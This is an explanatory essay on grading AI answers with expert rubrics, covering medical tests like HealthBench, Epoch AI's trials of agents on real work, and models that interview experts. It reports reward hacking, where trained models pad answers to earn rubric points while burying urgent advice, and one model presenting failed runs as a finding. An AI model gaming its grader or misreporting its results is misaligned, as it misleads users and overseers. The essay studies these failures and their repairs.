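Suppose a parent writes at night that their six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C. A physician drafts this invented rubric, and a grader applies it to two answers:

| Criterion | Points available | Long answer | Short answer |
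|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical help now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lists warning signs, such as poor feeding | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Explains how to take the temperature accurately | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Warns against giving medicine without a doctor's advice | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 10 |

The long answer is 1,200 words. It first explains that fevers are common, then covers thermometers and warning signs, and advises getting help in the last paragraph. It meets every criterion and scores 100%. The short answer says only that a baby this young with a fever needs a doctor now, and it scores 50%.

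The physician would reject the long answer and send the short one, because a frightened parent may stop reading before the end. The rubric has no criterion for the order of the advice, probably because no physician would think of ordering it that way.

The physician could add a 10-point penalty for putting anything before the urgent advice. The long answer would then score (20 − 10)/20, or 50%, the same as the short one. A bigger penalty would rank them correctly, but it wouldn't apply to an answer that put the urgent advice first and then spent a page explaining why most fevers are harmless.

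### HealthBench and agreement between graders

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is a large medical test of this kind. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar test in Chinese, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. The model GPT-4.1 grades the responses, and OpenAI checked its verdicts against physicians'.

Far more physicians took part than the three to six surgeons who typically contribute to a gold-standard list. But there were about 19 conversations for every physician, so the total doesn't show how many considered any one case. A physician who wrote a list alone would probably leave things out, as the surgeons did.

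*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading models with human graders on medical and science answers. The models' macro-F1 scores were between 0.79 and 0.81, within the range of agreement between human graders on HealthBench and a similar test of professional reasoning. A good model can therefore apply a rubric about as reliably as a person. Agreement also depends on the criterion. The tutors who checked GPT-4o's scores for Cho and colleagues agreed well about whether a reply was useful (a reliability of 0.82 out of 1) but less well about whether it sounded human (about 0.6).

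High agreement between graders doesn't show that the criteria are right. Any two careful graders would agree that the long answer about the baby contained all four items.

### Models that satisfy the rubric and answer worse

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a request, a grader scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. A model may learn to raise its score without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking.

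Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions. In some runs the grader was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and makes more mistakes, and in others the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had just begun to pass and calculated the share that three leading models all rejected. With the weaker grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the stronger one, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was to pass a criterion that required two things when the answer contained only one, so experts can help by splitting such criteria in two.

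Problems remained even with better grading. When the leading models judged answers using the rubric, they chose those of the medical model trained with the stronger grader on 85.8% of requests, but without the rubric they chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

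This is probably because the rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to checking facts or avoiding unwanted content. An expert can list the facts that belong in an answer but not every way it might mislead. However, an automated process generated these rubrics from sample answers, so physicians might have written better ones. HealthBench's physicians gave 22.5% of the weight to checking facts or avoiding unwanted content, which is still a small share.

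*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, on automatically written medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench. The model's score on physicians' criteria for individual conversations rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the criteria, agreed among physicians, for whether an answer gets the main decision right.

Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both agreed criteria for that case. One criterion was that long text must not bury the advice to see a doctor. Physicians had put this standard into words, but a model could still gain points on the longer lists of criteria while violating it.

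To find out why, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the training score changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as the score changed when they reworded an answer. A model trained on this score is therefore rewarded more for adding items than for getting the decision right.

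They fixed this by grouping the criteria. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated fault, such as delaying urgent care. In the example of the baby, one group worth 20 points could contain the urgent advice and the rule against burying it. The other three criteria would form a second group worth 10. The long answer passes only the second group and scores 10/30, or 33%. The short answer passes only the first and scores 20/30, or 67%, so the ranking now matches the physician's.

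In the experiment, grouping raised the trained model's score for correct decisions from 26.0 to 36.8 and its score on the longer lists to 35.0. The untrained model still did much better on the decision, but its answers were cautious and missed most of the listed items.

Language models judged the answers in both studies, and physicians might have rated the trained models less harshly. But two judges from different model families agreed, without seeing a rubric, that the untrained Qwen3-4B gave better medical answers. They preferred the trained versions for creative writing and general dialogue, so the damage from training depends on the subject. It may be greatest where one wrong decision makes the rest of the answer useless.

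Other researchers have tried different repairs:

- HealthBench Professional, a later set of 525 clinicians' requests described in *InclusionMed* (2026), adjusts scores for the length of the answer. This may discourage padding, but in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, cutting the trained model's answers by 42% did not improve its decisions.
- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model can't keep working towards the same list.
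- *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in a rubric and repairs them before training starts.
- *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's mistakes.

The last of these resembles how ripple-down rules grow, except that the changes don't come from an expert looking at a case. A developer could also show a physician a high-scoring answer beside a better one and ask what distinguishes them. When reading a real answer, the physician may recognise a fault they would not have thought to forbid.

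### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Experts can also judge work without writing down their criteria. In early 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, judged AI agents this way on tasks from his own job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the approach as subjective evaluation on realistic tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the agents failed all of them. This approach lets an expert reject an answer for a fault that nobody foresaw. But other people can't check the expert's standard, and it may vary from day to day, as Goldberg suspected of the psychologists' ratings.

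For a larger test in October, Epoch wrote down what it expects of its employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and planning research. Each model had about as much background information as a new employee and tried each task once without help.

The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it. They treat 100% as the score at which a model could take over a task, so success on easy items can't make up for a serious mistake.

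When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then mistakenly presented these failures as a key finding about the models. It would have earned credit under a criterion such as "states a key finding", but a researcher who has run similar experiments would suspect the set-up.

In November, Epoch tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for employees, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

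Epoch's tasks come from one small employer, so the results may not apply to other jobs. People who know that a model produced a chart may also judge it more harshly or more kindly than a colleague's. MYCIN's evaluators avoided this bias because they didn't know who had written each prescription.

### Language models as interviewers

A language model can also interview the experts. Several interviews cover much more than one, but human analysts rarely have time for many, so using a model would help.

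A designer could base such an interviewer on the older methods. The model receives the transcript so far and a list of what a complete rule needs, such as a cue, an action, conditions and exceptions. After each answer, it identifies what is missing and asks about the most important gap. Suppose a technician says, "If the pump's just humming, I leave it alone." This answer gives a cue and an action but no limit, so the model asks, "What would you hear just before you shut it down?" The technician says it sounds like gravel going through the pipe.

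If the model now suggested cavitation (vapour bubbles forming and collapsing in the liquid), the technician might simply agree, as the baker might have agreed with the trainee. A better question would be what the technician noticed first the last time this happened.

To merge several interviews, the model splits the transcripts into single claims and matches those that mean the same thing. It should record who made each claim and in what circumstances. If one technician stops the pump at once when it rattles and another first checks the inlet valve, a summary such as "respond promptly to unusual noise" fits both but is of little use to a trainee. The disagreement should go back to the two technicians, who may have different pumps in mind.

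The model can use a table to track which topics each expert has covered. If nobody has mentioned starting the pump in freezing weather, it can add that topic to the next technician's interview. But the topics have to come from manuals, earlier interviews or the model's training, so a topic missing from all three won't appear in the table.

*Expert Mind* (Cervera, 2026) proposes a system for energy companies whose senior engineers will soon retire. It uses a language model after the interview instead of during it. The engineers give structured interviews of 60 to 90 minutes and think aloud while working on real or simulated problems. Software transcribes the recordings, and a Claude model extracts facts, decision criteria, warning signs, and lessons learned. The engineer approves each item before it goes into a database. Other employees can then ask questions in ordinary language and get answers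 that cite the stored items.

Expert Mind is a design, and Cervera reports no test results. The paper's figures are targets, such as achieving accuracy above 85% and reducing the time new staff need to settle in by more than 20%.

Each item gets a confidence score based on how many source documents support it. Knowledge that appears in no document would therefore tend to get the lowest score, even though it is the main reason for interviewing the engineer. In the main accuracy test, the same engineer rates the system's answers and might approve their own mistaken explanations. Cervera also plans ratings by other specialists, who might catch some of these errors.

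Cho and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Zuin and colleagues and by Kuks and colleagues, in which language models question employees to gather information spread across an organisation. If each employee can already state their part, the model mainly has to find the right people and put the parts together. Success at this would not show that a model could draw out one expert's tacit knowledge, such as how a roof felt to a fire officer.

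People may also answer a machine differently than they would a human interviewer. The Irish Times' *Would you tell an AI interviewer what you really think?* (2026) raises this possibility for surveys, but experts have other reasons to hold back or speak freely. A technician might admit a forbidden shortcut to a program more readily than to a colleague, or might hide it because the employer will keep the transcript. Experts may also explain less when no listener looks confused. A program that receives only text can't see a technician feel the pump casing for vibration, which a human analyst could ask about.

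The older methods supply questions for an AI interviewer and ways to test it. Researchers could randomly assign similar experts to a human analyst or a model, give both interviewers the same probes and the same time with each expert, and score the transcripts against a gold-standard list made from other experts' interviews. They should also compare the transcripts with recordings of the experts at work, since a human and a model using the same probes may miss the same things.
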